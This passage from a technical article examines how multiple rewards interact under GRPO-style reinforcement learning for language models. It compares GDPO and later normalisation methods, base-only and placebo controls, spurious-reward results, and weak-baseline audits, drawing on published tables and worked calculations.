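The simplest remedy is to subtract the group mean without dividing by the standard deviation. In a group of wrong answers, the advantage is then λ times the difference between an answer's added score and the group's mean added score, so a small coefficient has a small effect. But dilution remains, and with five line counters, the right answer in the worked group would still have an advantage of −1.63.

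Removing the division rescued Wang's agents, but it made results worse for Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) in *GDPO*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model to call software tools, with a correctness reward between −3 and 3 and a format reward of 0 or 1. Over five runs, the model produced the correct format 76% of the time with ordinary GRPO and 0% of the time without the division. Accuracy was also slightly lower without it. The division likely helped the model learn the format by amplifying the small format reward in groups where correctness tied, which is the same effect that harmed Wang's agents.

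Removing the mean as well seems to be a mistake. *Are complicated loss functions necessary for teaching LLMs to reason?* compares a simplified GRPO with training on raw rewards. With raw rewards, accuracy on GSM8K fell for all three models, from 53.1% to 44.7%, 72.7% to 63.6%, and 43.3% to 41.1%.

Another option is to drop the groups in which every attempt fails. In Wang's experiment, this discarded between 23% and 77% of the samples at each step, and the agent finished about ten points below one trained without the prediction reward. The filter has to use the base reward alone, because the added term makes the total rewards in these groups differ. Software that drops groups only when the total reward is constant would keep the groups that cause the problem.

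### Normalising each reward separately

Liu and colleagues propose a different change, Group reward-Decoupled Normalization Policy Optimization (GDPO). It computes a separate advantage for each reward within the group, multiplies each one by a weight, and adds them up:

$$A_i = \sum_{j} w_j \, \frac{r_{ij} - \mathrm{mean}(r_j)}{\mathrm{std}(r_j)}$$

Here r_ij is the score that reward j gives to output i. A final step rescales the sums over the whole training batch.

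They did this because adding the rewards first loses information. GRPO gives two answers with totals of 0 and 1 the same pair of advantages as two answers with totals of 0 and 2, although the second pair may differ on two rewards instead of one. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that GRPO can't distinguish between combinations of rewards with the same total. *Decomposer* (2026) makes the related complaint that the rewards with the largest variance can dominate the sum, whatever the designer intended.

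Separate normalisation restores the coefficient's effect in groups where every answer is wrong, because the coefficient multiplies the advantage after it has been normalised. The final rescaling can undo some of this. For a single reward, *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) shows that if only a quarter of the groups in a batch have any variation in reward, the rescaling doubles those groups' advantages.

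Separate normalisation can dilute the base reward further, though. In the worked group with one line counter and equal weights, the normalised rewards sum to 0.73 for the right answer, 0.42 for each of the long wrong ones and −1.58 for the short wrong one. The right answer leads the long wrong ones by 0.31 before the final rescaling, compared with 1.57 under ordinary GRPO. The base reward had more influence under GRPO because a right answer was worth 4.5 points and the extra lines only 2. GDPO removes that difference in scale, so the designer has to restore it through the weights.

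The published results conflict. In Liu and colleagues' tool-calling test, GDPO raised accuracy from 30.2% to 32.8% and correct formatting from 76% to 81%. They also trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics with an added reward for staying under 4,000 tokens. On AIME, a competition for strong high-school students, the model scored 29.8% before training, 23.1% after GRPO and 29.4% after GDPO. GDPO avoided most of the accuracy loss that the length reward caused under GRPO, but didn't improve on the starting score.

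Jiang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *DVAO*, found that GDPO did very badly on mathematics. They combined an accuracy reward with one for length in mathematics and one for format in tool use. The table shows average accuracy:

| Method | Mathematics, 4B model | Mathematics, 8B model | Tool use, 3B model | Tool use, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, accuracy reward only | 39.9% | 52.6% | 36.6% | 52.3% |
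| Rewards added, then normalised | 39.0% | 46.3% | 51.0% | 58.4% |
| Rewards normalised separately | 38.8% | 45.4% | 53.5% | 44.3% |
| GDPO | 13.4% | 14.7% | 52.7% | 60.1% |
| DVAO | 42.2% | 47.5% | 56.7% | 63.0% |

On mathematics, policies trained with GDPO almost always kept to the length limit but rarely got the answer right. The method in the third row, which is GDPO without the final rescaling, did about as well as simple addition, so separate normalisation alone doesn't explain the failure. Liu and colleagues, however, report that leaving out the rescaling occasionally made their training fail. The two groups used different models, and it isn't clear which difference matters.

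Two other reports describe poor results with GDPO variants. Wang tried a GDPO-style variant with the prediction reward. It did not collapse, but its success rates in the final evaluation were 27.9% and 32.1% for two seeds, against 42.9% and 40.7% without the reward. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a set of practical lessons with annotated training logs, lists four GDPO variants that all failed. It attributes the failure of the plain version, which had five rewards, to dilution.

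### Successors to GDPO

DVAO, the method Jiang and colleagues propose, weights each reward in proportion to its standard deviation within the group. This weight cancels the division by the standard deviation in the reward's separate advantage, so the combined advantage is the summed reward minus its mean, divided by the sum of the standard deviations instead of the standard deviation of the sum. Within a group, DVAO's advantages are therefore GRPO's advantages multiplied by a single factor. The right answer in the worked group would still have a negative advantage with five line counters, and the coefficient still cancels in a group where only the added reward varies. DVAO's better scores must come from how it balances groups against each other. On mathematics with the 8B model, training on accuracy alone still did better than DVAO.

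When two rewards are correlated, GDPO counts their shared part twice. *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization* (Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues, 2026) removes the correlation before adding the advantages. With three rewards, this method produced higher training reward than GDPO in all seven seeds, but slightly, though not significantly, lower accuracy on new questions. The correction can also give a reward a negative effective weight. In a mathematics run where the accuracy and format rewards almost coincided, the policy learned to break the format, and the format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13. With weights of 1 and 0.3, an effective weight turns negative whenever the correlation exceeds 0.55, which could easily occur in a pool of similar generated rewards.

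Other successors change the weights during training. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* adjusts them for rewards that the policy has already mastered. *SAW* (2026) adapts them to the stage of training, after observing that the correctness reward levelled off while format was still changing. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) argues that GDPO still weights rewards implicitly, and that conflicting rewards will interfere with each other however the designer normalises them.

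### Giving the added reward only to right answers

Changing the reward itself may be more reliable than changing the weights. When Liu and colleagues reduced the weight of the length reward from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5, the share of overlong answers hardly changed. The length target was much easier to reach than a correct answer, and the policy optimized for it first. They then gave the length reward only to correct answers. For a 7-billion-parameter model, AIME accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3% with GRPO and from 53.1% to 57.7% with GDPO. The share of answers over the length limit also rose, from 2% to 29% with GRPO and from 0.2% to 12% with GDPO.

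In the worked group, this kind of gate would give the line counter's point to the right answer and nothing to the others. The advantages would go back to +1.73 and −0.58, however many counters the designer added. In a group of wrong answers, the counter would give every answer zero and have no effect. The added reward therefore can't guide the policy on questions the policy never gets right, where extra guidance would be most useful. When all the answers are right, the added term still has full weight whatever its coefficient, but it can only favor some right answers over others. *What Broke & Why* also recommends gating, although the one GDPO variant it describes as gated ran out of memory before learning anything.

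If the added term is a penalty, a gate of this kind can make a right answer score lower than a wrong one, because only right answers receive the penalty. A penalty of 5 points would lower the right answer's total from 8 to 3, below the 3.5 for a wrong one. The designer can avoid this by replacing the penalty with a bonus for right answers that don't have the fault.

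## The base-only control

Added rewards can dilute the base rewards, reinforce them or give the policy something new to learn, and reading the reward code does not reveal which effect will be largest. The base-only control measures the net result by comparing policies trained with and without the added set. Let B be the sum of the base rewards, S the sum of the added ones, and F the separate measure of success. The effect of adding the set is

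$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}[F(\mathrm{train}(B + S))] - \mathbb{E}[F(\mathrm{train}(B))]$$

where 𝔼 is the average over seeds.

Δ measures the effect of adding the whole set of terms to one particular base under one training method. It does not show why the set helped, since the content of the terms, their mere presence, or their selection from the pool could each produce the same Δ. In the GSM8K study, Δ was about 22 percentage points, from 43.8% to 66.0%. The control rules out the possibility that 500 steps of any reinforcement learning would have done as well, but leaves those three explanations open.

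### What has to match

The formula has the same training procedure in both terms. Suppose the run with added rewards used a different procedure, train′. The comparison then mixes two effects:

$$F(\mathrm{train}'(B+S)) - F(\mathrm{train}(B)) = [F(\mathrm{train}'(B+S)) - F(\mathrm{train}'(B))] + [F(\mathrm{train}'(B)) - F(\mathrm{train}(B))]$$

The first bracket is the effect of the added rewards, and the second is the effect of the new procedure. Separating them takes a base-only run under train′. These are the main things to match:

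| Setting | Rule for the base-only run |
|---|---|
| Starting model | The same weights, compressed in the same way. Neither run should continue from a policy that a screening run has already trained. |
| Prompts | The same questions and instructions, including any tags or sections that only the added rewards score. |
| Steps | The same number of updates and answers per update, with the same learning-rate schedule. |
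| Total compute | A second base-only run that also gets the training steps the search used. |
| Tuning effort | As many attempts at finding good settings as the other run had. |
| Normalisation | The same formula for turning rewards into advantages. |
| Answer parsing | The same parser, sampling settings and number of attempts per question. |

The prompt for Wang's household agents asked them to predict at every step what they would observe next. An 8-billion-parameter agent given this prompt, but not trained on its predictions, succeeded in 52.1% of games, compared with 45.0% with the ordinary prompt. The intervals overlap, so the difference may be due to chance, but it would be easy to overlook the prompt and attribute those seven points to the reward.

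The learning-rate schedule matters if the runs differ in length. Ahmadi and colleagues lower the rate along a curve that ends at step 500. A policy taken at step 500 of a 2,000-step run would still be training at a high rate, so it would be a poor match for one that had finished a 500-step schedule.

### Added rewards that did worse than the base

Wang and colleagues ran the equivalent of a base-only control on nine grid puzzles, in which the environment rewards only success. The table shows success rates for five of them after 3,000 episodes, averaged over ten seeds:

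| Puzzle | Environment's reward only | Generated reward, first attempt | Generated reward, revised | Hand-written reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LavaGap | 64.4% | 38.2% | 54.4% | 63.1% |
| FourRooms | 27.2% | 19.9% | 23.3% | 17.7% |
| DoorKey-5×5 | 99.8% | 85.3% | 99.7% | 99.9% |
| DoorKey-8×8 | 2.3% | 58.3% | 97.6% | 100.0% |
| KeyCorridor | 11.7% | 31.2% | 86.7% | 29.2% |

On LavaGap, where the agent has to get past lava to reach a goal, revising the reward raised success by 16 points, but the agent did better still with no generated reward. Without the first column, the revision would look like progress. FourRooms, which tests navigation between rooms, shows the same pattern. On DoorKey-8×8, the key-and-door puzzle described earlier, the agent did better with a generated reward.

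Based on the published spreads between seeds, the environment's reward beat the first attempts by 2.7 standard errors on LavaGap and 3.0 on FourRooms, which is fairly strong evidence that those functions did harm. It beat the revised functions by only 1.2 and 1.5 standard errors, so the revised functions may have been harmless.

### The cost of the search

The revised rewards in the table had an advantage because finding each one took up to 1,500 episodes of trial runs, on top of the 3,000 in the final run. When Wang and colleagues gave the environment's reward all 4,500 episodes, success rose only to 4.7% on DoorKey-8×8 and 12.9% on KeyCorridor, so extra training explains very little of the gain over the base on these puzzles. It may explain more of the gain from revision. With 4,500 episodes, success with the first-attempt rewards rose from 31.2% to 54.8% on KeyCorridor, which closed more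 than 40% of their gap to the revised rewards, although results on this puzzle varied widely between seeds.

On the simulated hopper, the generated reward replaces the default reward, so the control is the default alone. The default's return rose from 453 to 882 when it had the same total budget as the revised reward. The original version of the revised reward had reached 525. By the formula above, its apparent gain of 72 is a loss of 357 from the reward plus a gain of 429 from the larger budget.

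It is also legitimate to match only the final run, which some may consider fairer because the system discarded the policies from the trial runs and trained the final one for only 1,000 episodes. That comparison tests whether the reward is better for training, and the result is unclear, since a difference of 72 points is only about 1.2 standard errors. Matching the total tests whether the search was a good use of compute, and on the hopper it clearly was not.

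In the second comparison, the amount of training the base-only control should get depends on how often the designer will reuse the reward. The GSM8K search used 50 screening runs of 500 steps each, or 25,000 steps, and the final run added 500 more. For a single model, the fair comparison is therefore 25,500 steps of base-only training, 51 times what the study's control received. If twenty similar models will use the same rewards, each model's share of the search is 1,250 steps, and the fair comparison falls to 1,750 steps.

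A very long base-only run may not be the best use of that budget, because GSM8K has only 7,473 training questions and the run would repeat them many times. The designer could instead do many short base-only runs with different settings. Even one base-only run of 2,000 steps, the length Ahmadi and colleagues suggest for training with the best rewards, would be informative. It would take about as long as four screening runs, or a little over three hours on their hardware.

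### Tuning effort

Comparing two runs at identical settings can be unfair, because the best learning rate or coefficient for one may be poor for the other. The designer should put the same effort into tuning each run. In the GSM8K study, the search tried 50 rewards and seven combinations, while the base-only control had one run at one learning rate.

Wang and colleagues show how much a single setting can matter. One of their comparisons was random network distillation (RND), a general-purpose bonus for reaching unfamiliar situations. It trains one network to predict the output of another, fixed network with random weights, and uses the prediction error as a reward. The error is large in situations that the first network has rarely seen. With a coefficient of 0.1, which they had not tuned, RND scored 13.2% on DoorKey-5×5, a puzzle that agents almost always solve with the environment's reward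 alone. They later tried three coefficients, again with ten seeds each:

| RND coefficient | DoorKey-5×5 | DoorKey-8×8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 100.0% | 0.9% |
| 0.1 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.5 | 4.5% | 0.4% |

On the smaller puzzle, RND ruined the agent's performance before tuning, but after tuning the agent solved the task perfectly. On the larger puzzle, none of the three values helped. A weak result from an untuned competing method is therefore hard to interpret, since tuning can reverse it or change nothing.

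The prompts given to the reward-writing model should also be equivalent for first attempts and revisions. In the first comparison, the model wrote its first attempts from a brief prompt but received a list of common mistakes when it revised them. Wang and colleagues then gave both stages a full description of the puzzle and the same advice. On KeyCorridor, the first attempts by Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 52.1% and the revised versions 46.5%, whereas the revised versions had scored 55 points higher in the original comparison. Across three language models and two puzzles, none of the six differences between first and revised rewards was significant after correction for multiple tests.

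### Normalisation

Removing the division by the standard deviation saved Wang's agents from collapse, and this creates a trap for anyone choosing a baseline. After training, Wang tested the final policies on 140 household games each, which gives more reliable figures than the small evaluations during training:

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter agent | Success rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Usual GRPO, no prediction reward, first seed | 42.9% (35.0–51.2) |
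| Usual GRPO, no prediction reward, second seed | 40.7% (32.9–49.0) |
| Usual GRPO, no prediction reward, third seed | 48.6% (40.5–56.8) |
| No division, prediction reward added | 52.9% (44.7–61.0) |
| No division, no prediction reward | 57.9% (49.6–65.8) |

The agent with the prediction reward beat all three ordinary baselines, and led the one with the same seed by 10 points. But it scored 5 points lower than the agent with the same normalisation and no prediction reward. The 10-point lead therefore combines a 15-point gain from the change in normalisation with a 5-point loss from the reward.

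Neither figure is precise. Treating the games as independent samples gives a 95% interval of roughly −17 to +7 points for the effect of the reward. The two runs without the division had one seed each, and the ordinary baselines differ by 8 points between seeds. The matched comparison therefore removes the main reason to think that the prediction reward helped, but it does not prove that the reward did harm.

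Each training method needs its own base-only run for the same reason. Wang also tried REINFORCE++, which normalises over the whole batch, and RLOO, which compares each attempt with the average of the others in its group. In evaluations during training, the prediction reward lowered success from 55.2% to 48.4% with REINFORCE++ and from 44.8% to 40.6% with RLOO. Comparing REINFORCE++ with the reward (48.4%) to RLOO without it (44.8%) would have shown a gain.

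Even this careful study lacks a matched baseline for one comparison. In a synthetic puzzle with hidden rules, the best agent with a prediction reward succeeded in 34.3% of games, against 10.7% for an agent without one. Only the second agent trained with the division. Wang notes the mismatch and leaves the missing run to future work.

The agents being compared must also be tested the same way. Wang's ordinary 8-billion-parameter agent scored 32.8% in the small evaluations near the end of training and 45.0% over 140 games. Comparing the lower figure with a rival's score over the 140 games would have given the rival an advantage of about 12 points.

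### The untrained model as a second baseline

A policy can beat base-only training and still be no better than the model was before any training. If u is the untrained model's accuracy, the total improvement in the GSM8K study splits into two parts:

$$66.0 - u = (43.8 - u) + 22.2$$

The study reports no score for the untrained Llama, so it shows only the 22-point gain from the discovered rewards over base training. If the untrained model scored 10% because it rarely used the required tags, base training would have added 34 points before that gain. If it scored 60%, base training would have lowered the score by 16 points, and most of the gain from the discovered rewards would have been recovery of that loss.

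The published score of 77.7% makes the second case worth checking. Compression probably explains only a small part of the gap between that score and the base-only 43.8%. Meta's model card *Llama 3.2 1B*, which also covers the 3B version, lists 72.9% for a version whose weights were compressed to four bits by a simple method. Ahmadi and colleagues also compressed their weights to four bits, but with different software. Meta's compressed model still scores higher than the best trained policy, even when flexible parsing is used to score the policy.

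The other known differences are Meta's worked examples and the study's answer tags. Unreadable answers probably do not explain most of the gap. A chart in the study shows that policies trained with most of the 50 rewards had recall above 0.8. If the base-only policy was similar, it gave a readable answer to at least 89% of questions and got about half of those wrong. In that case, a model that can solve three-quarters of such problems was failing at the arithmetic or the reasoning in this format. It may have written too little working, since none of the base rewards gives credit for reasoning steps. If so, a reward for writing three lines would recover an ability that worked examples also bring out.

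Testing this requires no training. The designer can run the untrained model on the 1,319 questions with the study's own prompt, with an added instruction to show the working in several lines, and with worked examples. Each run should use both parsers, and the trained policies should get the same prompts. If the second prompt brought the untrained model to 65%, the discovered rewards would have achieved only what one sentence of instructions can. The rewards might still be useful to someone who can't control the prompt, but they would not have improved the model's reasoning.

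### Audits of weak baselines

Other studies have the same problem. In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven popular papers on reinforcement learning for language models, several of which reported gains from random rewards or from the model's own confidence. Most of the papers gave the starting model a score well below the one published by its makers or by a standardised evaluation. In quite a few, the trained model scored lower than the starting model does when properly evaluated. Possible causes of the low starting scores include the wrong answer format, poor parsing, unsuitable sampling temperatures (which control how random the output is), low limits on output length and a lack of worked examples.

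One of the seven papers reported a gain of 28.8 points on 500 competition problems from training Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, to give correct answers. Before training, the model scored about 49% in the paper but scores about 64% in a standardised evaluation, so the low starting score could account for about half of the gain.

A weakness of this argument is that it compares the trained model under one evaluation with the starting model under another. A better evaluation might raise both scores and leave the gain intact. Chandak and colleagues concede that it is not entirely fair to compare a trained model without worked examples to an untrained one with them, but they argue that a method said to improve reasoning should at least beat a change of prompt that requires no training. They also ask researchers to publish their trained models and individual answers, so that others can test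 both models in the same way.

Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) avoided this weakness in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* by testing starting and trained models with the same software. They found that reinforcement learning gave little or no significant gain to models already trained on a stronger model's written reasoning. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME competition, the gains of recent 1.5-billion-parameter models fell within the variation seen when the researchers repeated the test on the common starting model. Models without instruction tuning gained more, but often still scored below the instruction-tuned versions their developers had already released. For such a model, the instruction-tuned release is another baseline worth including.

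The same work shows that a baseline can easily come out low by accident. Changing the sampling temperature moved a model's score by up to 15 points, and running the same model on different hardware moved it by up to 8. Papers in this area had used temperatures from 0 to 0.7 and from 1 to 64 attempts per question. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend finding the best temperature for each model and comparing the models at those temperatures, which in effect gives each model the same tuning effort instead of the same settings.

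*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) describes three more ways a gain can be inflated. The trained model may get a larger budget at test time than the baseline, the test questions may have leaked into the training data, or training may teach the model to answer confidently where it previously declined. Guessing instead of declining can raise accuracy even if the model knows no more than before. Reporting the share of questions with a readable answer for every run, including the base-only one, would expose this third problem.

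Reinforcement learning had a similar correction before language models became its main subject. *Benchmarking Bonus-Based Exploration Methods on the Arcade Learning Environment* (Ali Taïga, Fedus and colleagues, 2019) compared added rewards for exploring in Atari games while keeping the learning algorithm fixed. The newer bonuses gave no significant improvement on *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with rare rewards, or on the other games where exploration is hard. On easier games, they sometimes performed worse than a simple rule that occasionally picks a random action.

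### When the base is too sparse to learn from

On DoorKey-8×8, the agent that received only the environment's reward hardly ever reached the goal, so an agent given almost any helpful hint would have done better. A designer might leave out such a control on the grounds that it is unfair.

Wang and colleagues' results are a good reason to keep the base-only control. The environment's reward was also sparse on LavaGap and FourRooms, but it beat the generated rewards there. Without running the control, the designer could not have known which puzzles required more than that reward. If the base alone fails, that is a finding about the task, and it means the added set did something the base could not.

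The objection is right that a rise from 2.3% to 97.6% does not show that the language model wrote especially good rewards, because the starting point was so low. A second comparison, with a plain hand-written reward, helps. On DoorKey-8×8 the hand-written reward reached 100%, so the generated one was no better than ordinary human effort. On KeyCorridor the hand-written reward reached only 29.2%, against 86.7% for the revised reward, which is much better evidence for the search. A generic bonus such as RND is also worth including. RND failed on DoorKey-8×8 at all three coefficients, which suggests that encouraging exploration was not enough.

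Under GRPO, the designer can check before training whether the base reward is too sparse. If the policy has a 2% chance of solving each prompt, a group of four answers has a 92% chance of containing no correct one. If the base rewards only correctness, those groups have no effect on training, and the base-only run produces a model close to the untrained one. Choosing easier prompts for both runs could let the base-only run learn. If every run still fails, the comparison can't be used to judge the rewards. This happened on another of Wang and colleagues' puzzles, where no method succeeded more than 1% of the time.

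The GSM8K study does not have this problem, because its base rewards give partial credit and its starting model could already answer most such questions.

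## Content-free terms as a control

A gain over base-only training doesn't show that the content of the new rewards mattered, because added terms alter the advantages within a group whatever they measure. To isolate the effect of content, a designer can replace the added set S with a placebo set S̃ of similar scale and spread. The effect of adding S then splits into two parts:

$$\Delta = \big(\mathbb{E}[F(\mathrm{train}(B+S))] - \mathbb{E}[F(\mathrm{train}(B+\tilde S))]\big) + \big(\mathbb{E}[F(\mathrm{train}(B+\tilde S))] - \mathbb{E}[F(\mathrm{train}(B))]\big)$$

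The first bracket is the effect of content, and the second is the effect of having extra terms. The base-only control measures only their sum, which was about 22 points in the GSM8K study. If a placebo had raised accuracy by 15 points, content would account for 7 of the 22. If a placebo had lowered accuracy by 10 points, the effect of content would be 32 points, more than the base-only control shows. The study has no placebo run, so either is possible.

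### Random rewards that raised scores

In June 2025, Shao, Li and colleagues reported in *Spurious Rewards* that meaningless rewards could improve Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba. They trained it with several poor rewards in place of the usual reward for correct answers and tested it on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. A reward given at random half of the time raised accuracy by 21.4 percentage points. A reward for putting the answer in a box raised it by 13.8, and one that treated a wrong answer as correct raised it by 24.1. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1, according to the conference version of the paper.

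Only the first of these poor rewards is a placebo. The box reward depends on the response, and the wrong-answer reward requires knowing which answers are wrong, so both carry information.

The result depended heavily on the model. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty rewards, notes that Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse with random rewards. Even Qwen's gains largely vanished on the 2025 AIME competition.

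Part of Qwen's gain also came from the low starting score discussed in the previous section. Random rewards took the model to about 71%, only 7 points above the 64% that the untrained model scored in a standardised evaluation. A follow-up by the same team, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, found a meaningless prompt that raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points over its default prompt.

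### Clipping, memorised answers and prior ability

Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to clipping, GRPO's limit on the ratio between a token's new and old probability. With the usual limit of 1.2, a token with a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6 before clipping stops rewarding the increase, while a token with a probability of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Over many random updates, this could favor whatever the model already does often. Qwen2.5-Math often writes code as part of its reasoning, and its accuracy rises as it does this more often. *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5*, an Interconnects newsletter article on the research, reports that about 65% of the model's answers contained code before training and over 90% did after training with spurious rewards.

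Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, trained the same model on coin-flip rewards with and without clipping. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose without it. They also calculated that the unclipped training signal was at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This calculation is weaker evidence than the training runs, because the unclipped signal averages out to zero under coin-flip rewards, while a small, consistent bias from clipping could add up.

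Another explanation is that the model had already been trained on the test problems. Given the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) argues that spurious rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested the idea on newly generated arithmetic problems, where correct rewards produced steady improvement and random ones gave small, unstable gains or none.

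Chen and colleagues object that random rewards also helped a Llama model trained on a stronger model's outputs. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps, although training without clipping later broke down. But they acknowledge that both the original Llama and the stronger model show signs of having been trained on MATH-500, so this test can't rule out memorised answers.

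Their own explanation is that strong models suffer less from random rewards, because they produce fewer wrong answers that could be rewarded by accident. If c of the G answers in a group are right, the expected loss compared with correct rewards is

$$\frac{c\,(G - c)}{G}$$

In a group of 16, the loss is 4 when eight answers are right and 1.75 when either fourteen or two are. This fits the reported observation that training is steadier for models with high accuracy, but it explains less convincingly why those models improve. Coin-flip rewards give right answers no advantage on average, so the formula measures the whole learning signal that correct rewards would have provided.

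In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether the answers alone determine the outcome. They took two checkpoints (saved copies) of OLMo-2, an openly documented language model, from different points in its original training, and trained both on identical responses with identical coin-flip rewards. When the responses came from the earlier checkpoint, the later checkpoint gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. When they came from the later checkpoint, the later one gained 13.7 points and the earlier one 2.9. The model being trained therefore seems to matter as well as the answers, but the evidence is limited. Only one of six planned tests remained significant after correction, and it measured the size of the changes regardless of their direction.

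*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open, partly because the studies used different models, prompts and clipping settings. The explanations also don't exclude each other, since a model may have memorised some answers and have unused ability on other problems.

### Thirty-two runs on one OLMo checkpoint

Mao and colleagues also provide the best data on how much random-reward runs vary. They used generated arithmetic word problems, which makes memorised answers an unlikely explanation, and held out 200 for testing. They started from an OLMo-2 checkpoint that answered 20.5% correctly and ran 500 GRPO steps with groups of four responses, rewarding each response by a fair coin flip.

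Two of the conditions replaced the training questions with random tokens. One kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, show the reasoning and put the answer on a marked line. The other removed the instruction and the labels for the question and answer. The test always used real problems with the instruction.

| Training prompt | Runs | Best | Mean | Median | Gained over 10 points | Ended at 5% or less |
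|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real problem and instruction | 32 | 78.0% | 14.0% | 6.8% | 3 | 15 |
| Random tokens and instruction | 32 | 68.5% | 17.5% | 13.5% | 4 | 8 |
| Random tokens only | 32 | 23.0% | 20.4% | 20.5% | 0 | 0 |

With the instruction, the best run reached 68.5%. Without it, every score recorded during training stayed between 14.5% and 23%. But the best run is very unrepresentative, at 51 points above the mean of its group, or 3.2 times the standard deviation of 16.2 points. That mean is 3 points below the starting score, and 19 of the 32 runs ended lower than they began.

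The two conditions used the same 32 seeds, so the runs can be compared in pairs. The seed that reached 68.5% with the instruction reached 21.0% without it. In every pair, accuracy moved further from its starting point with the instruction, and the average change was 12.6 points with it and 1.1 points without it. That difference is highly significant. Four runs with the instruction made large gains and none without it did, but this difference is not significant (p = 0.125). Training with the instruction was therefore more volatile but no better on average. The instruction may not be the only cause, because the prompts without it also excluded digits and words related to mathematics.

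Qwen2.5-7B showed a similar pattern with eight seeds per condition. Its final scores ranged from 0% to 91.5% with the instruction and from 43% to 51% without it. The average for Llama 3.1 8B fell from 25.5% to 16.6% with the instruction, although one run reached 64%.

Mao and colleagues prove that coin-flip rewards don't push the policy in any direction on average, before the optimiser and other parts of the update modify that push. Rewards of 1, 0, 1, 0 are as likely as 0, 1, 0, 1, and GRPO's advantages for the two cases are opposites, so they cancel on average. But a single run receives only one sequence of flips, so the policy still moves, in a direction that depends on what the model writes in response to the prompt. A prompt about mathematics can change how the model does mathematics, in some useful ways and many harmful ones.

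Some of the improvement also comes from how the models present their answers. The main scores accept an answer without the required marker. When Mao and colleagues trained 37 OLMo-2 checkpoints on real problems with random rewards, 15 runs ended at or above 50%. Under strict scoring, none of those 15 reached 50%, and eleven scored zero. Before training, some models also lost marks because they answered the question and then made up another, and the scorer took the wrong number from the second one. Stopping one OLMo-3 checkpoint at the end of its first answer raised its score from 15.5% to 53%. A random update that stops a model from continuing past its answer could therefore look like a large gain in arithmetic.

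### Meaningless targets in an auxiliary loss

Wang compared real content with placebos in a different part of training. Besides rewarding the household agent for good predictions, Wang tried teaching it the correct predictions directly through an auxiliary loss. This second training objective makes a given target text more probable, as in supervised learning. The reward for completing tasks stayed the same.

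The placebos replaced the correct predictions with meaningless targets. These are the results for the 4-billion-parameter agent over 140 games, all with the same seed:

| Target of the auxiliary loss | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No auxiliary loss | 42.9% |
| Correct predictions | 68.6% |
| Correct predictions, shuffled among situations | 81.4% |
| Random words in the format of a prediction | 87.1% |
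| Random words without the format | 67.9% |

The three placebos averaged 78.8%, compared with 68.6% for the correct predictions. With a second seed, the shuffled predictions scored 67.9% and the correct ones 57.9%. Repeating the usual updates with no auxiliary target gave 48.6%, so extra computation explains little of the gain. Without the placebos, readers could easily have concluded that the agent benefited from learning how its surroundings behave.

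The evidence that correct content was unnecessary is stronger than the evidence that meaningless content is superior. In the small evaluations during training, the correct predictions averaged 60.9% over three seeds and the two leading placebos averaged 66.2%, with wide variation in both. Content may also matter for safety. With an 8-billion-parameter agent, the correct targets drove success to zero in two of three seeds, while the single run with shuffled targets reached 79.3%.

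This experiment tested an auxiliary loss rather than a reward. An auxiliary loss makes its target more probable whether or not the policy would have written it, whereas a reward can only strengthen or weaken outputs the policy has already produced. GRPO also never normalises the auxiliary loss. Random words worked as targets, but that is no reason to expect random rewards to help. The result does show why experiments need a separate control for content.

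### Building a placebo reward

Four simple designs differ in how much of the real term they keep:

| Placebo | What it preserves | What it destroys |
|---|---|---|
| The same constant for every response | The average score | All variation, so it has no effect under GRPO |
| A coin flip for each response | The average and approximate spread | The link to the response, ties between scores and changes in spread during training |
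| Real scores shuffled among responses to the same prompt | Every score in the group, including ties | The link between each score and its response |
| Random noise of matched variance | The spread, at each stage of training if the designer wishes | The link to the response, the exact scores and ties |

A constant term is useful only as a test of the software. Adding 2 points to every response's reward raises the group mean by 2 and doesn't change the standard deviation, so the advantages should equal those of base-only training. If they differ by more than rounding error on the same batch, the code has a bug. The constant must go to every response, because adding it only to correct answers would increase the correctness reward.

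Coin flips are easy to add, but their values must be chosen to match the line counter's variance. In the worked group described earlier, the line counter gave scores of 1, 3, 3 and 1, with a variance of 1. Flips worth 1 or 3 points also have a variance of 1 in the long run, but the average variance within a group of G independent flips is only (G − 1)/G, or 0.75 for groups of four. Values of about 0.85 and 3.15 would raise that average to 1. The flip must also be new each time a response is scored. If the software computed it from the text, the same response would always earn the same score, and the policy could learn which responses score higher.

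Shuffling is usually the best choice for a discovered reward. The designer scores all the responses to a prompt with the real function, then randomly reassigns the scores among them. In the worked group, the single right answer has one line and would receive 1 or 3 points with equal probability, for an advantage of 1.49 or 1.65. Each wrong answer would average −0.52 whatever its length, whereas the real counter gives −0.08 to the long ones and −1.33 to the short one. Shuffling removes the incentive to write more lines but keeps the disturbance that the scores cause.

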